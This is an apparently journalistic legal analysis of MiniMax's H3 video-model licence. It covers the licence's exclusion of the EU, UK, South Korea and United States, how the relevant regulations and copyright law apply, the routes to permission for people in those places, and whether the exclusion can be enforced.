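The hobbyist's case is difficult because the hobbyist is inside the EU and ignores the license, while the fourth step deals with a company outside the EU that builds a product. The test in EU product law is generally whether an online offer targets people in the EU. MiniMax can point to its license, which excludes the EU, and the Commission could answer that MiniMax put the files on a site Europeans use every day.

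### Why the API undermines the exclusion

MiniMax sells API access to H3 in the EU, which is enough to place the model on the EU market. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, including versions its developer makes by distillation. Under this approach, the distilled checkpoints available for download are still H3. MiniMax must therefore meet the five duties for H3 whether or not its license lets developers in the EU run the weights.

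The API may also prevent MiniMax from using the fourth step. The guidelines refer to excluding "the model" from the EU, not one way of supplying it. The Indian company could argue that MiniMax had already put H3 on the EU market through the API and so remained its provider. MiniMax could reply that the Indian company had obtained only the weights, and only on terms that kept them out of Europe. Either side could be right, because the guidelines do not consider a developer that excludes the EU from one way of supplying a model but not from another.

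The list of excluded places also matches the AI Act poorly. The EU labels the Act a text with "EEA relevance", which means it expects Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to adopt it as well, but the H3 license excludes none of the three. A lawyer who had drawn up the list mainly to avoid the Act would at least have considered adding them.

### Outputs used in the EU

The EU AI Act can apply to a company that has never offered a product in Europe. Article 2 extends it to providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system professionally. If a Singapore studio makes an advertisement with H3 and runs it in Berlin, the Act can therefore cover the studio, and possibly the provider of the AI system it used.

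To avoid the AI Act entirely, a developer would have to keep both the model and its clips out of the EU. The license's ban on Outputs would serve that purpose, though MiniMax has not mentioned it.

How well the ban would work depends on which of two inconsistent wordings in the Act applies. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that the preamble refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article refers to output that is used there. If intention matters, MiniMax can cite the ban as evidence that it did not intend H3's clips to reach Europe. If actual use is enough, the ban helps only by reducing the number of clips that get there.

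The Act seems the most plausible legal reason for such a ban, but it better explains why someone first wrote the clause than why MiniMax needed it. Tencent's license, which MiniMax seems to have copied, already banned Outputs in the EU. MiniMax also lets API customers show H3 clips in the EU, so the ban cannot keep the company outside the Act. The guidelines on excluding a model set no requirements for its output.

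### Marking synthetic media

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate video, images, sound or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Professional users must disclose deepfakes, with lighter requirements for obviously artistic or fictional works. These rules also apply to systems released as open source.

The marking duty began on 2 August 2026. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems that were on the market before 2 August. MiniMax launched the hosted version of H3 on 31 July, so it could use the extension for that product if European customers had access by 1 August. It released the weights on 3 August, too late to qualify for the extension.

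The weights may not have needed marking on the day of their release, because Article 50 applies to AI systems and a set of weights is only a model. A download that includes everything needed to generate a video looks more like a system, but the Act does not define exactly when a model becomes a system. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary of the changes, also describes the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 as a draft when the amendment appeared in late July. This supports MiniMax's claim that the requirements for video were still being worked out.

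Excluding the EU reduces MiniMax's exposure to the duty to mark AI-generated video, because a person who runs H3 at home can delete the marking step from the code. The duty still applies to every clip that MiniMax's own service delivers in Europe. This should not be a great burden, since the company can mark clips on its own servers before sending them to customers and already has to label AI-generated video in China.

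### The ban on nudification and child abuse material

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act bans AI systems that make realistic intimate pictures or videos of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

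The ban covers an app built to undress people in photographs. It also covers a general video generator if the banned material is a foreseeable and repeatable result that requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. The preamble lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, and responding to reports of abuse.

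H3 accepts photographs of people as reference material, so this kind of misuse is easy to foresee. Some of the listed safeguards would still work in a downloaded copy. For example, a model trained on little nudity will be worse at producing it wherever it runs. But the download doesn't include MiniMax's server-side filters, so running the model without them hardly seems like a significant modification.

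It is unclear how readily the released weights produce such material. The developer of the uncensored model Sulpur 2 asked MiniMax about training H3 further for similar content, which suggests that the original may not produce it well. Adding that ability would be a much bigger change than leaving out a filter, and MiniMax would have a good argument that it was no longer responsible for the result.

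The EU also recognized that developers cannot control open models the way they control a website. When people get around the safeguards, the provider only has to take reasonable corrective measures, and the preamble lists open-source release as a factor in deciding what is reasonable. To release H3 in Europe, MiniMax would have had to show that it had built adequate protection into the download.

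This ban supports MiniMax's distinction between weights and the API better than any other EU rule. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June, and the EU published it nine days before the date of the H3 license, so MiniMax's lawyers had good reason to consider it. But it cannot be the original reason for the list of territories, because Tencent's list is older.

The exclusion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. MiniMax still needs adequate safeguards on the hosted service, and it might also be held responsible for the weights if the Commission decided that posting them publicly had made them available in the EU.

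### Copyright in Europe

European courts have begun to consider whether model weights contain copies of protected works. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that the memorized text counted as a copy inside the model. By the same reasoning, distributing weights that can reproduce a film character could infringe copyright in Germany.

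The ruling makes excluding the EU a sensible precaution, for much the same reason as excluding the United States. But it came from a lower court and concerned lyrics, and a character is harder to identify inside a model than a line of text. The exclusion also would not protect MiniMax from a claim over clips that its API delivers to German customers.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, so being based in Shanghai or Singapore does not exempt MiniMax. Neither MiniMax nor 박 identified a Korean provision that H3 might break, but three provisions of the Act could matter.

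The most relevant provision is Article 31, on transparency. A company that offers a product based on generative AI must tell users so in advance and label what the product generates. If a generated video could pass for a real one, the company must make the label clear to viewers. It has more freedom over how to label artistic works, so that the label does not spoil them.

The government's guidance places these duties on the company that offers the product directly to users, so MiniMax has them for its own consumer service. If it had licensed the weights to a Korean startup, the startup would have had to label the videos from its app. A filmmaker who only uses a generator has no labelling duty under the Act. Excluding South Korea therefore spares MiniMax very little work, since others would have had to do most of it.

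The Act also requires foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a local representative if they have annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won, AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million), or an average of a million Korean users a day. MiniMax easily meets the AI service threshold if worldwide revenue counts, but perhaps not if only sales in Korea count. Either way, the exclusion is unlikely to change whether MiniMax must appoint a representative, because people who download the weights for free add nothing to its revenue.

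The third provision imposes safety duties on models whose training took at least 10^26 operations. By the rule of thumb above, H3 would have needed about 500 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, so it is almost certainly far below it.

The Act's maximum fine is also small, at 30 million won (about $20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, so MiniMax faced none when it wrote the license and could face one in late January 2027 at the earliest.

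Other Korean laws offer a somewhat better explanation. After a national scandal in 2024 over sexual deepfakes of students and teachers, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch such material. These laws target the people who make, share or view the videos, not the developer of a general video model, but a company could reasonably worry about being named in the next scandal. Copyright is uncertain too, since Korea's three main broadcasters sued the internet company Naver in 2025 over its use of their news to train AI.

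Excluding South Korea leaves MiniMax's duties under the country's AI Basic Act essentially unchanged. If Korean regulation was the reason for the exclusion, MiniMax was probably reacting more to the law's novelty than to its requirements.

### Online safety and intimate images in the UK

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's or South Korea's. Its closest equivalent on content safety is the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and to protect children. The Act can apply to foreign services with a significant number of British users, and fines can reach £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue.

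The Act regulates services, so whether it applies to a generator depends on how people reach it. Ofcom, the UK regulator, said in 2024 that the Act covers a site where people share AI-generated videos just as it covers any other video-sharing site. A tool that returns a clip only to the person who requested it may fall outside the main duties, though separate rules require age checks on services that publish pornography. MiniMax's consumer site could well be covered. A file of weights on someone's own computer is not an online service, so excluding the UK from the license doesn't change MiniMax's duties under the Act.

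In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, produced sexualized pictures of real people on a large scale, and the British government promised to extend the Act to chatbots it had not covered. MiniMax had some reason to call the British position uncertain, but the uncertainty was mainly about hosted services, which MiniMax kept available in the UK.

The criminal law bears more directly on MiniMax's concern about weights. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent has been an offense in England and Wales since January 2024. Creating one, or asking someone else to create it, became an offense in February 2026. Making a realistic but artificial image of child abuse has been illegal for decades. These offenses apply first to the person who makes or shares the image. A developer who supplies a general tool is not normally guilty of what a stranger does with it, unless the developer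 intended to help or believed that supplying the tool would assist a crime.

The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying software made or adapted to generate child abuse images. The government also announced plans in December 2025 to outlaw nudification tools. The bill's offense would not cover H3 in its original form, but it would cover a version trained to generate child abuse images. The exclusion might slightly reduce MiniMax's risk by making it harder to argue that the company had encouraged such a version in Britain, but it does little to stop anyone from making one.

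English law gives people no general right to control the use of their likeness. Data protection law can apply to realistic images of living people, and a celebrity can sue over a false endorsement. Neither depends on whether an advertiser used MiniMax's API or a downloaded copy of H3, so likeness is a weak reason for treating the two differently in the UK.

### Copyright in the UK

British copyright law is still unsettled on training AI models. The existing exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a wider exception that would let copyright owners opt out, and musicians, writers and film companies objected strongly. In March 2026 the government reported to Parliament that it no longer preferred that option, but it did not choose a replacement.

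The law on distributing weights is clearer, and it currently favors developers. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It continued to argue that the model was an "infringing copy", which Stability could not lawfully bring into the country. In November 2025 the High Court rejected this argument because the weights did not store Getty's pictures.

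On that reasoning, MiniMax could have offered the H3 weights in Britain without distributing copies of anyone's films, even if it had trained the model on those films in China. But Getty obtained permission to appeal, and the Munich court took a very different view of memorized works a week after the London judgment. A cautious lawyer would not have treated the High Court's ruling as final. The exclusion gives MiniMax some protection if the law changes, but none for infringing clips that British customers generate through the API.

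## How can people in the excluded territories get permission?

People in the United States, the EU, the UK and South Korea can use H3 through the hosted API without special permission. To run the weights, they can apply to MiniMax for a formal license, buy a commercial license from Comfy, or negotiate their own agreement. Applying looks like the cheapest option, but MiniMax has not made clear what an applicant receives.

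### The hosted API

An agency in Lyon can open an API account, pay for each clip and show the results anywhere, including in France. According to Atlas Cloud, the API terms set no revenue limit and don't require customers to display H3's name. A hundred five-second clips would cost $70 at Atlas Cloud's August prices, and MiniMax charged slightly less.

API customers agree to MiniMax's general Terms of Service, which cover all its products and were updated in April 2026. They also agree to its Open Platform terms, which cover the API, have been in effect since 30 March, and prevail if the two conflict. Under the general terms, access to a service may depend on "geographic availability", and MiniMax may suspend or discontinue services at any time unless the product terms or a negotiated agreement prevent it. The promise to keep H3's API open worldwide comes from the license Q&A, so a business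 in Seoul that depends on the API has a public assurance but perhaps not a contractual right.

Between customers and MiniMax, customers own what they submit and what H3 generates, but that doesn't guarantee them a copyright. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a competitor might be free to copy a clip made from a short prompt. Atlas Cloud mentions no way to opt out of MiniMax's use of customer material to improve its services, so an agency with a confidential product would have to negotiate an opt-out or run the model itself.

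MiniMax promises to defend API customers against patent and copyright claims, but not those that arise from the customer's own data, from combining the service with something MiniMax didn't supply, or from continuing after a notice to stop. The first exception matters for H3 because people often give it their own reference material. If an advertiser uploads a photograph without permission and the photographer sues over the resulting clip, MiniMax could probably decline to help. The second might apply to an editor who mixes H3 clips with other footage.

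The promise doesn't cover trademark claims, so customers would have to deal with those alone, even if H3 added a logo they hadn't asked for. Atlas Cloud points to one of MiniMax's own demonstration clips, in which H3 produced a web page with a legible Nike swoosh. The prompt named a sportswear site as a style reference and included a photograph of a shoe, but it didn't ask for a logo.

People who use H3 through another company, such as subscribers to Comfy's cloud plans, have a contract with that company and need to check whether it offers any such protection.

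### The application form

MiniMax's Q&A links to an application form for anyone in the four territories who wants to run the weights. In August the form was on Feishu, a workplace app owned by ByteDance, which competes with MiniMax in video generation. MiniMax promised to move the form to its own domain, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

The Q&A offers this route to "organizations", and the form required the full legal name of the applicant's company. A developer on Hugging Face asked what an individual should enter to receive the authorization as a natural person. According to Atlas Cloud, MiniMax's Ryan Lee replied that independent developers could enter "Personal/None".

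Entering "None" in the company field lets an individual submit the form, but the developer who asked also wanted to be sure that the license would name the right person. A record with no company name may not do that, so an applicant would want a written reply that identifies them by name.

### Review or automatic approval

MiniMax has described the approval process in three ways, each less demanding than the last:

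1. In the Q&A, MiniMax says it "may authorize usage" after reviewing the planned deployment and confirming that suitable safeguards are in place.
2. In his statement on the exclusion, Lee said that licenses "will be issued" to applicants who commit to adding safeguards that meet local legal requirements.
3. When the developer asked what a hobbyist would have to demonstrate, Lee answered, "apply will auto get access".

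The second and third are compatible if submitting the form counts as making the commitment. An applicant could promise to follow local law, and MiniMax could approve the application without anyone reading it. The Q&A is harder to reconcile with approval without review, because someone has to look at safeguards to confirm that they exist. Another person in the discussion asked how MiniMax would verify that applicants wouldn't misuse the model, and MiniMax doesn't seem to have answered.

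Lee may have meant that only individuals get automatic approval, since he was replying to a question about hobbyists. It would make sense for a person at MiniMax to read applications from companies that want to put H3 in a product. Or he may have been writing quickly and meant that applicants could expect approval. Atlas Cloud takes the reply literally and calls the form "effectively self-serve".

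If MiniMax automatically approves everyone who applies, that weakens its stated reason for the exclusion, because a form nobody reads would not restore its control over the weights. MiniMax would still have each applicant's name and a promise it could cite later, perhaps in the studio lawsuit, but it would not screen out people likely to make clips of copyrighted characters such as Spider-Man.

The terms of the formal license don't seem to be public, which is a bigger problem for applicants. It is unclear whether the license covers commercial use, permits the holder to show clips in all four territories, or allows MiniMax to revoke it. Someone who applied and then ran H3 in reliance on Lee's forum reply could argue that MiniMax had consented, and a court might well be sympathetic, but it would be much better to wait for the formal license.

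The process doesn't seem to have changed substantially since August. On 4 November, 江 reported that people and companies in the four territories still had to contact MiniMax separately for authorization. The report doesn't describe a new procedure or give the number of applications MiniMax has approved.

### The license that Comfy sells

Comfy began selling commercial licenses for H3 in late August 2026, in partnership with MiniMax. In early November, it still called itself the only official reseller on its *MiniMax H3 is here* page. The license lets buyers run H3 on their own hardware and also covers MiniMax's audio and music models.

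Buyers may sell the clips they make, train H3 further on their own characters or products, and use it for clients. The license forbids sublicensing the model, running it as a service for others, and offering it through marketplaces or services that route requests between models.

Comfy offers two tiers. The Professional tier is a fixed-price monthly license for up to ten users and includes only the distilled versions of the model that are already public. The Enterprise tier is an annual agreement priced by volume, with no limit on users, and it includes the undistilled weights. According to Comfy's announcement, Enterprise customers also get new releases as they ship. Comfy publishes no prices for either tier, so buyers have to request a quote through a contact form.

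### Whether Comfy's license lifts the territorial bar

Comfy says its licenses are "available globally", but none of its pages about them mentions the Excluded Territories. The phrase could mean that a buyer may use H3 anywhere, or only that Comfy will sell to customers anywhere. In the second case, Comfy's license would add commercial rights to the H3 license but leave the territorial ban in place, so a studio in Texas that bought one couldn't use those rights there.

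The broader reading is more likely. Comfy is based in San Francisco and promises buyers full rights to "use, sell, and ship" what they generate. MiniMax's official reseller would be unlikely to sell a license that couldn't be used in its own country. Section II of the H3 license also lets MiniMax grant separate permission, and nothing obvious prevents it from doing so through a reseller. Comfy says it already passes on one kind of permission from MiniMax, because its license for Music 3 covers the written authorization that companies with more than $20 million in revenue need.

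Still, "probably" is not good enough for an agency whose client's lawyers have read section V.4. The agency should ask for a contract that:

- names the country where it will run H3
- permits it and its clients to show the clips in all four territories
- overrides the ban in V.4 and Exhibit A
- says whether it can keep using existing clips after the license ends

The last point is easy to miss with a monthly license, but an advertisement might run for a year after the studio that made it cancels its subscription.

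### Who needs a commercial license

Comfy says anyone who runs MiniMax models locally for business, client work or products needs a commercial license. But according to Atlas Cloud, section IV.1 of the H3 license requires separate written authorization only when the user's commercial products and services bring in more than $20 million a year.

| User running the weights locally | H3 license, as reported | Comfy's account |
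|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist in Osaka | Free | Free |
| Small studio in Osaka | Free, including commercial use | Must buy a license |
| Company in Osaka above $20 million | Needs written authorization | Must buy a license |
| Hobbyist in Texas | Needs separate permission | Free |
| Small studio in Texas | Needs separate permission | Must buy a license |

The H3 license should prevail, because MiniMax granted those rights directly to downloaders and a reseller can't revoke them through a help page. MiniMax also doesn't seem to have changed the terms, since 江 still described free commercial use below $20 million in November, more than two months after Comfy started selling. A small studio in Osaka therefore doesn't need to buy anything.

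Comfy's statement is more accurate for its American and European customers. A small studio in Texas does need permission, but the reason is its location, not its commercial work. Hobbyists in Texas need permission too, which Comfy's account overlooks. ComfyUI Wiki's *Comfy Is Now the Official Reseller of MiniMax H3 Commercial Licenses* makes the same mistake when it says that anyone can still run the weights locally for free if the use is non-commercial.

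Comfy may have wanted a rule that was easy to explain, and it has an obvious interest in a broad one. It knows that MiniMax's licenses can include a revenue threshold, because it correctly describes the one for Music 3.

It is less clear which revenue counts toward the threshold. Atlas Cloud and 江 both refer to revenue from the user's commercial products and services, but neither says those products must use H3. A carmaker with $5 billion in sales that uses H3 for one advertisement would be over the limit if all its products count, and probably under it if only products built on H3 do. It would be safer for the carmaker to assume it needs authorization. Atlas Cloud says companies can request this by emailing MiniMax, which is separate from the form for the four territories.

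On both sides of the threshold, section IV.2 requires a commercial product or service that uses H3 to display the name "MiniMax H3" prominently in its user interface. Atlas Cloud takes this to mean an app or website, not a finished film, which seems right because a film has no user interface. A studio that sells finished advertisements would therefore not have to show the name. The "Powered by MiniMax H3" credit in section III.3 is optional, as is a label identifying the material as AI-generated.

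The threshold and the duty to display the name are terms of the public license, so they apply in the four territories only if a separate license repeats them. If the formal license extends the public terms to an excluded territory, a small studio in Lyon could use H3 commercially for free once MiniMax approved it. The studio would then have little reason to pay Comfy, except for a clearer contract or the undistilled weights. Comfy's pages don't mention the duty to display the name, so a buyer building an app should ask about that too.

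### The Nvidia and Pika projects

Two projects from late October suggest that larger organizations can get their own agreements. On 28 October, researchers from Nvidia and MIT released Open-H3-Regenerate-2K, according to 东方财富网's *一周两项开源成果，英伟达、Pika接连“深挖”MiniMaxH3*. Pika released its H3 Flex model two days later.

The Nvidia and MIT team left H3's main network unchanged and trained a small add-on to raise the resolution. The team cut the processing time for a clip of about five seconds from 87 seconds to 22 on one Nvidia B200 chip. Users can run the add-on themselves, but MiniMax offers its own 2K module only through the paid API. If MiniMax authorized the add-on, it allowed a free alternative to one of its paid services.

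江 reports that the Nvidia-linked project operates under a license from MiniMax. The report doesn't give the fee, the duration or the countries where the team may work, and it quotes nobody from either company about the license. 江 adds that large companies generally want more from such deals than the legal right to use the weights, including custom development, technical support and help with deployment.

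The evidence that Pika got permission is weaker. The headline of 江's report mentions Silicon Valley companies coming to negotiate licenses, and in context this probably includes Pika. But the report explicitly describes a licensing arrangement only for the Nvidia-linked project. Pika's work went well beyond hobbyist use. It trained H3 further on its own video and sound, then cut the generation steps from 50 to 6. It published the resulting add-ons and sells related services through its API, such as upscaling and splitting a soundtrack into separate tracks.

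Comfy's standard license wouldn't be enough for an American company that wanted to host H3 for others. It would need to deal with MiniMax directly. The San Francisco company fal sells a hosted version called H3 Max, but the terms on which it does so are unclear.

These agreements don't obviously help anyone else in the four territories. Neither project works without H3, and permission for Nvidia's researchers to publish an add-on doesn't allow a developer in Texas to run H3. MiniMax could have allowed the teams to pass on such rights, but neither report says that it did.

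### What different users can do now

Hobbyists can use the API or a hosted service such as Comfy Cloud, which offers five free runs. To run the model locally, they can submit the form with "Personal/None" as the company name and wait for written confirmation. Comfy's license is meant for commercial work, not hobby use.

A university laboratory can generate sample clips through the API, but it needs the weights to study or modify the model. The laboratory can apply for them as an organization and should say if it plans to publish clips or release a modified version. It should also ask about section V.3, which bars using H3 to improve other AI models and could seriously hinder research even after MiniMax lifts the territorial limit. MIT researchers took part in the project with Nvidia, so academic work on H3 in the United States is possible, at least with a large partner.

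A small studio will usually find the API easiest, because the studio can deliver clips to American and European clients without a separate license. If it needs to train H3 on its own characters or keep a client's material off MiniMax's servers, it can apply through the form and ask whether approval includes commercial use. If MiniMax doesn't give a clear answer, the studio can use Comfy's Professional tier instead.

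A large company can use the API too, though its lawyers may want different terms on confidential material. To run the weights, it can buy Comfy's Enterprise tier or negotiate directly with MiniMax. It will need a direct agreement with MiniMax to offer H3 to its own customers as a service.

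## Can the exclusion be enforced, and is it observed?

If someone ignores the exclusion, MiniMax could sue them for infringing copyright in the weights or for breaking the H3 license. But copyright may not protect weights, and the license binds only people who accepted it. In practice, people in the excluded territories seem able to download H3 freely, and there is no public sign that MiniMax has acted against any of them.

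### Copyright in the weights

Of the two claims, only the copyright claim could apply to a hobbyist in Texas who never agreed to the license. Copyright generally protects work created by a human author. MiniMax's engineers designed the network, chose the training data and wrote the code, but an algorithm set the values of the 33 billion parameters, so copyright may not protect them.

Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, first posted in December 2024, that model weights are largely not copyrightable. If so, a model's developer may have no copyright in the weights to license. They are probably right about American law, because copyright doesn't protect methods, and an engineer's choice of learning rate is a decision about how to make a model work. A photographer gets a copyright without choosing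 every pixel, but does so by choosing the subject, angle and light, which are visible in the picture. No American court seems to have decided whether weights are copyrightable.

MiniMax might have a stronger copyright claim in the UK, where the law gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them. It is unclear whether this rule covers weights, and the British government has consulted on abolishing it.

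Unfair-competition law may suit model weights better than copyright does. In 2025 a Beijing court used it to rule for Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app, against a rival that had copied the structure and parameters of a model that turns people into cartoons. South Korea has a broad rule against businesses exploiting the results of someone else's substantial investment. MiniMax could try that rule against a Korean company selling H3 without permission, but not against a student running the model at home. Trade secret law helps the owners of closed models but does not protect files MiniMax has published.

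Copyright protects the code MiniMax wrote to go with the weights, but people can run H3 without that code, for example with antirez's h3.c.

Even with a valid copyright, MiniMax would have good reasons not to sue in the United States. An owner can usually claim statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. For H3 those three months ended in early November, and it is unclear whether MiniMax registered. If it did not register in time, it would have to prove a loss, and a hobbyist who runs a free model costs it at most a few API fees. A defendant could also demand to know what MiniMax trained H3 on, which the company would strongly prefer not to discuss in an American court during the studio lawsuit.

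A takedown notice, a formal request that a website remove infringing material, would be much cheaper. Meta sent such notices in 2023 after the weights of its first Llama model leaked. Websites usually comply without waiting for a court to rule on the claim. MiniMax could probably get unauthorized derivative models removed from Hugging Face this way, but not copies people had already saved.

### Breach of contract

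A contract claim doesn't depend on copyright in the weights, but MiniMax would have to show that the user accepted the license. In 2002 a federal appeals court in New York refused to hold users to the terms of free Netscape software because the terms appeared below the download button, where users had no reason to look. Someone who downloads H3 by typing a command may never see its license either.

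Some people who redistribute H3 have been more careful. PipeNetwork's *MiniMax-H3-MLX-8bit*, a compressed version for Macs, includes the license and the warning "By downloading these weights you accept those terms." The Hugging Face page for *FastH3 Live*, a package that generates a continuous video stream, requires users to confirm that they are outside the four territories and accept the license before they can access the files. Those steps would be much better evidence of a contract than a license file among the downloads.

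Another of MiniMax's model licenses takes effect when a person accepts it or gets access to the materials. If the user breaches it, the company can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. A similar clause in the H3 license would help MiniMax, but a court could still ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms.

A business that displays "MiniMax H3" in its app, as the license requires of commercial products, can hardly claim that it didn't know whose model it was using. The same is true of a developer who copies the license into a new repository.

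Another problem is that US federal copyright law overrides state contract claims that are really copyright claims under another name, and courts disagree about which claims those are. Henderson and Lemley think this rule could defeat many restrictions in AI licenses. The territorial ban looks especially vulnerable, because most of the acts it lists (reproducing, modifying, distributing and displaying) closely match the rights in the US Copyright Act. A Hong Kong court applying Hong Kong law would not have to consider this rule.

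### A stranger who shows an H3 clip in Berlin

Suppose a shop in Berlin finds an H3 clip online and plays it in its window. According to Atlas Cloud, under section VI.4 of the license MiniMax claims no rights over Outputs, so it has given up copyright, the most obvious ground for objecting. MiniMax might not have had a copyright in the clip anyway, since German copyright requires a human creation. If the clip is protected, that is more likely because of the creative choices of the person who made it.

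The shop also made no promise to MiniMax, and finding a finished video doesn't make it a user of H3. MiniMax probably has no claim against an ordinary stranger like this. It might have one if the shop had known about the ban and persuaded a licensee to break it, although German courts require seriously improper conduct for that.

MiniMax could still sue a licensee who placed the clip there, such as a Singapore studio that booked the advertising space. Damages would be small, because MiniMax would struggle to show that a shoe advertisement in Berlin had cost it anything. An injunction is more realistic, because courts in the English tradition, including Hong Kong's, readily enforce an explicit promise not to do something. MiniMax could ask a Hong Kong court to order the studio to stop showing the clip, and the studio would have to take that seriously if it did business in Hong Kong.

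### Hong Kong courts and the duty to indemnify

The license's choice of Hong Kong law and courts (section IX) suits MiniMax, whose parent company is listed there, but is much less convenient for a small developer, who could spend more on Hong Kong lawyers than they ever earned from H3.

If the licensee's money was outside Hong Kong, MiniMax would need a court elsewhere to enforce a Hong Kong judgment. Singapore has a procedure for registering such judgments, and Japan's Supreme Court allowed the enforcement of one in 1998. Most American states enforce foreign money judgments but not foreign injunctions, and a defendant in Texas would first argue that they had never agreed to Hong Kong's jurisdiction. The jurisdiction clause is therefore most useful against licensees in the Applicable Territory. It wouldn't govern a pure copyright claim against someone who never accepted the license.

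The duty to indemnify MiniMax (section VI.3) similarly binds only licensees. If a licensed studio in Singapore made a Darth Vader advertisement and Disney sued MiniMax over it, MiniMax could claim its costs from the studio. It would have no such claim against a hobbyist in Los Angeles who made the same clip without becoming a licensee.

The value of the duty also depends on how much the licensee can pay. An independent developer in Osaka, for example, couldn't pay for a defense against Disney. The duty covers only claims arising from the licensee's use, so it probably wouldn't make users pay if the studios sued MiniMax over H3's training.

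MiniMax makes no comparable promise to people who run the weights. Atlas Cloud reports that, under section VII.2 of the license, MiniMax provides H3 "as is" and disclaims any warranty of title or noninfringement. If a court found that the weights contained unlawful copies of films, a company in Osaka that had built a product on H3 would have little chance of recovering its losses from MiniMax.

### Whether Hugging Face blocks downloads

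Two Chinese reports suggested that Americans couldn't get the files. On 3 August 凤凰网科技 carried an article saying that some Americans complained they 不能下载 H3, which can mean either that they were unable to download it or that they weren't allowed to. The next morning 电脑商情在线 published an article with much the same outline, but it said some users could no longer download H3 normally. It may have turned an ambiguous complaint into a technical one. Neither article quotes a user or describes an error message, and downloads of this size often fail for ordinary reasons.

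The evidence for open access is better. On 4 August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described in *PipeNetwork/minimax-h3-mlx* downloading about 115 gigabytes of model files with two commands. PipeNetwork's files made up 35.3 gigabytes, so roughly 80 must have come from MiniMax's own repository. Willison mentions no block or approval step, but he doesn't say where he was. Under MiniMax's Q&A, another user wrote that "nothing actually stops" people in the excluded territories from downloading H3.

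Hugging Face almost certainly doesn't block H3 by country, and MiniMax doesn't seem to have asked it to. The site does allow a partial block. Meta used a Hugging Face setting that rejects access requests from the EU for the Llama 3.2 models that accept images. MiniMax could also have made downloaders state their location and accept the license, as *FastH3 Live* does. People could lie, but MiniMax would have a record of what they had agreed to, which would help it in a contract claim and in the studio lawsuit.

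Shinku asked on Hugging Face how the exclusion could work when the site is American. The only answer was a link to the Q&A, which doesn't discuss the point. MiniMax can post its own files anywhere, because the license restricts licensees and not the owner. A developer in Osaka who uploads a modified H3 to the same site could be violating the license, since the upload arguably copies the model into the United States. If MiniMax objected, the developer could reply that the company had seen hundreds of other modified versions appear on the site and had not complained.

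MiniMax released H3-Image under the same exclusion in November, three months after H3. It again put the weights on Hugging Face, an American site, as EconoTimes reported.

### Downloads and derivative models

H3 had more than 24 million downloads and over 300 public derivative models just over three weeks after its release, according to 江. Those figures therefore date from late August, although the article appeared on 4 November. 江 gives no source for either one.

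The 24 million downloads can't all be complete copies on separate computers. The smallest working set of files is 42.5 gigabytes, so that many copies would require about a billion gigabytes of traffic. If the figure comes from Hugging Face, it counts requests for particular files, and a single server that reloads the model every day can add dozens. The derivatives are better evidence of serious interest because someone had to make and publish each one, but many are probably just compressed copies.

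Neither number shows where the users are. Some are very likely in the United States or Europe, but the counts don't show how many of those people ignored the license, obtained permission or were working on a server elsewhere.

### Work from inside the excluded territories

Some developers with ties to the excluded territories have worked on H3 publicly. FastVideo is an open-source project that began at the Hao AI Lab of the University of California, San Diego. In late August it released FastH3, a version of H3 that generates a clip in 4 passes through the main network instead of 49. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *FastH3 Preview v1* (2026), FastVideo made it with Nuva Lab and Nvidia's FastGen team, and it is up to 14 times as fast as H3 on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

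FastH3 is a substantial modification of H3. FastVideo's model card describes a training run on 32 Nvidia B200 chips. The run's label is dated 23 August, less than three weeks after MiniMax released the weights. If the team did that work in San Diego, it needed separate permission to copy and alter H3. The card says FastH3 inherits the H3 license but mentions no agreement with MiniMax.

The FastVideo team may well have had permission from MiniMax, which was offering approval to anyone who filled in a form. A university lab working with Nvidia would have had little trouble getting it. The reported license for a later Nvidia-linked project doesn't show whether FastVideo had permission, because it concerns different work. FastVideo's users can't assume that any permission the team has extends to them. People in the United States who download FastH3 under the H3 license still have no rights there.

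h3.c raises a narrower question. Its author, antirez, is the Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo. He published software, and ComfyUI Wiki's *h3.c* (2026) explains that users supply the weights themselves by placing the Hugging Face files in a folder. Publishing a program that can read H3's files is much easier to defend than distributing the files. But he could hardly have developed it without running the model. antirez describes work to make H3 faster on two kinds of Mac chip, with text, image, video and audio inputs all functioning. If he did this in Italy, he needed permission for the testing, and it is unclear whether he had it.

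MiniMax probably helped American chipmakers adapt H3. AMD and Intel both supported the model on the day of its release, as did the software project vLLM-Omni, according to 财经网's *MiniMax H3正式开源，华为昇腾、AMD、HuggingFace、ComfyUI等芯片厂商、开发社区Day 0适配* (2026). Engineers can't easily adapt a 33-billion-parameter model in a few hours, so they almost certainly had the files beforehand, and only MiniMax could have supplied them. This suggests that MiniMax consented in some form, though it doesn't show what the terms were or where the engineers worked.

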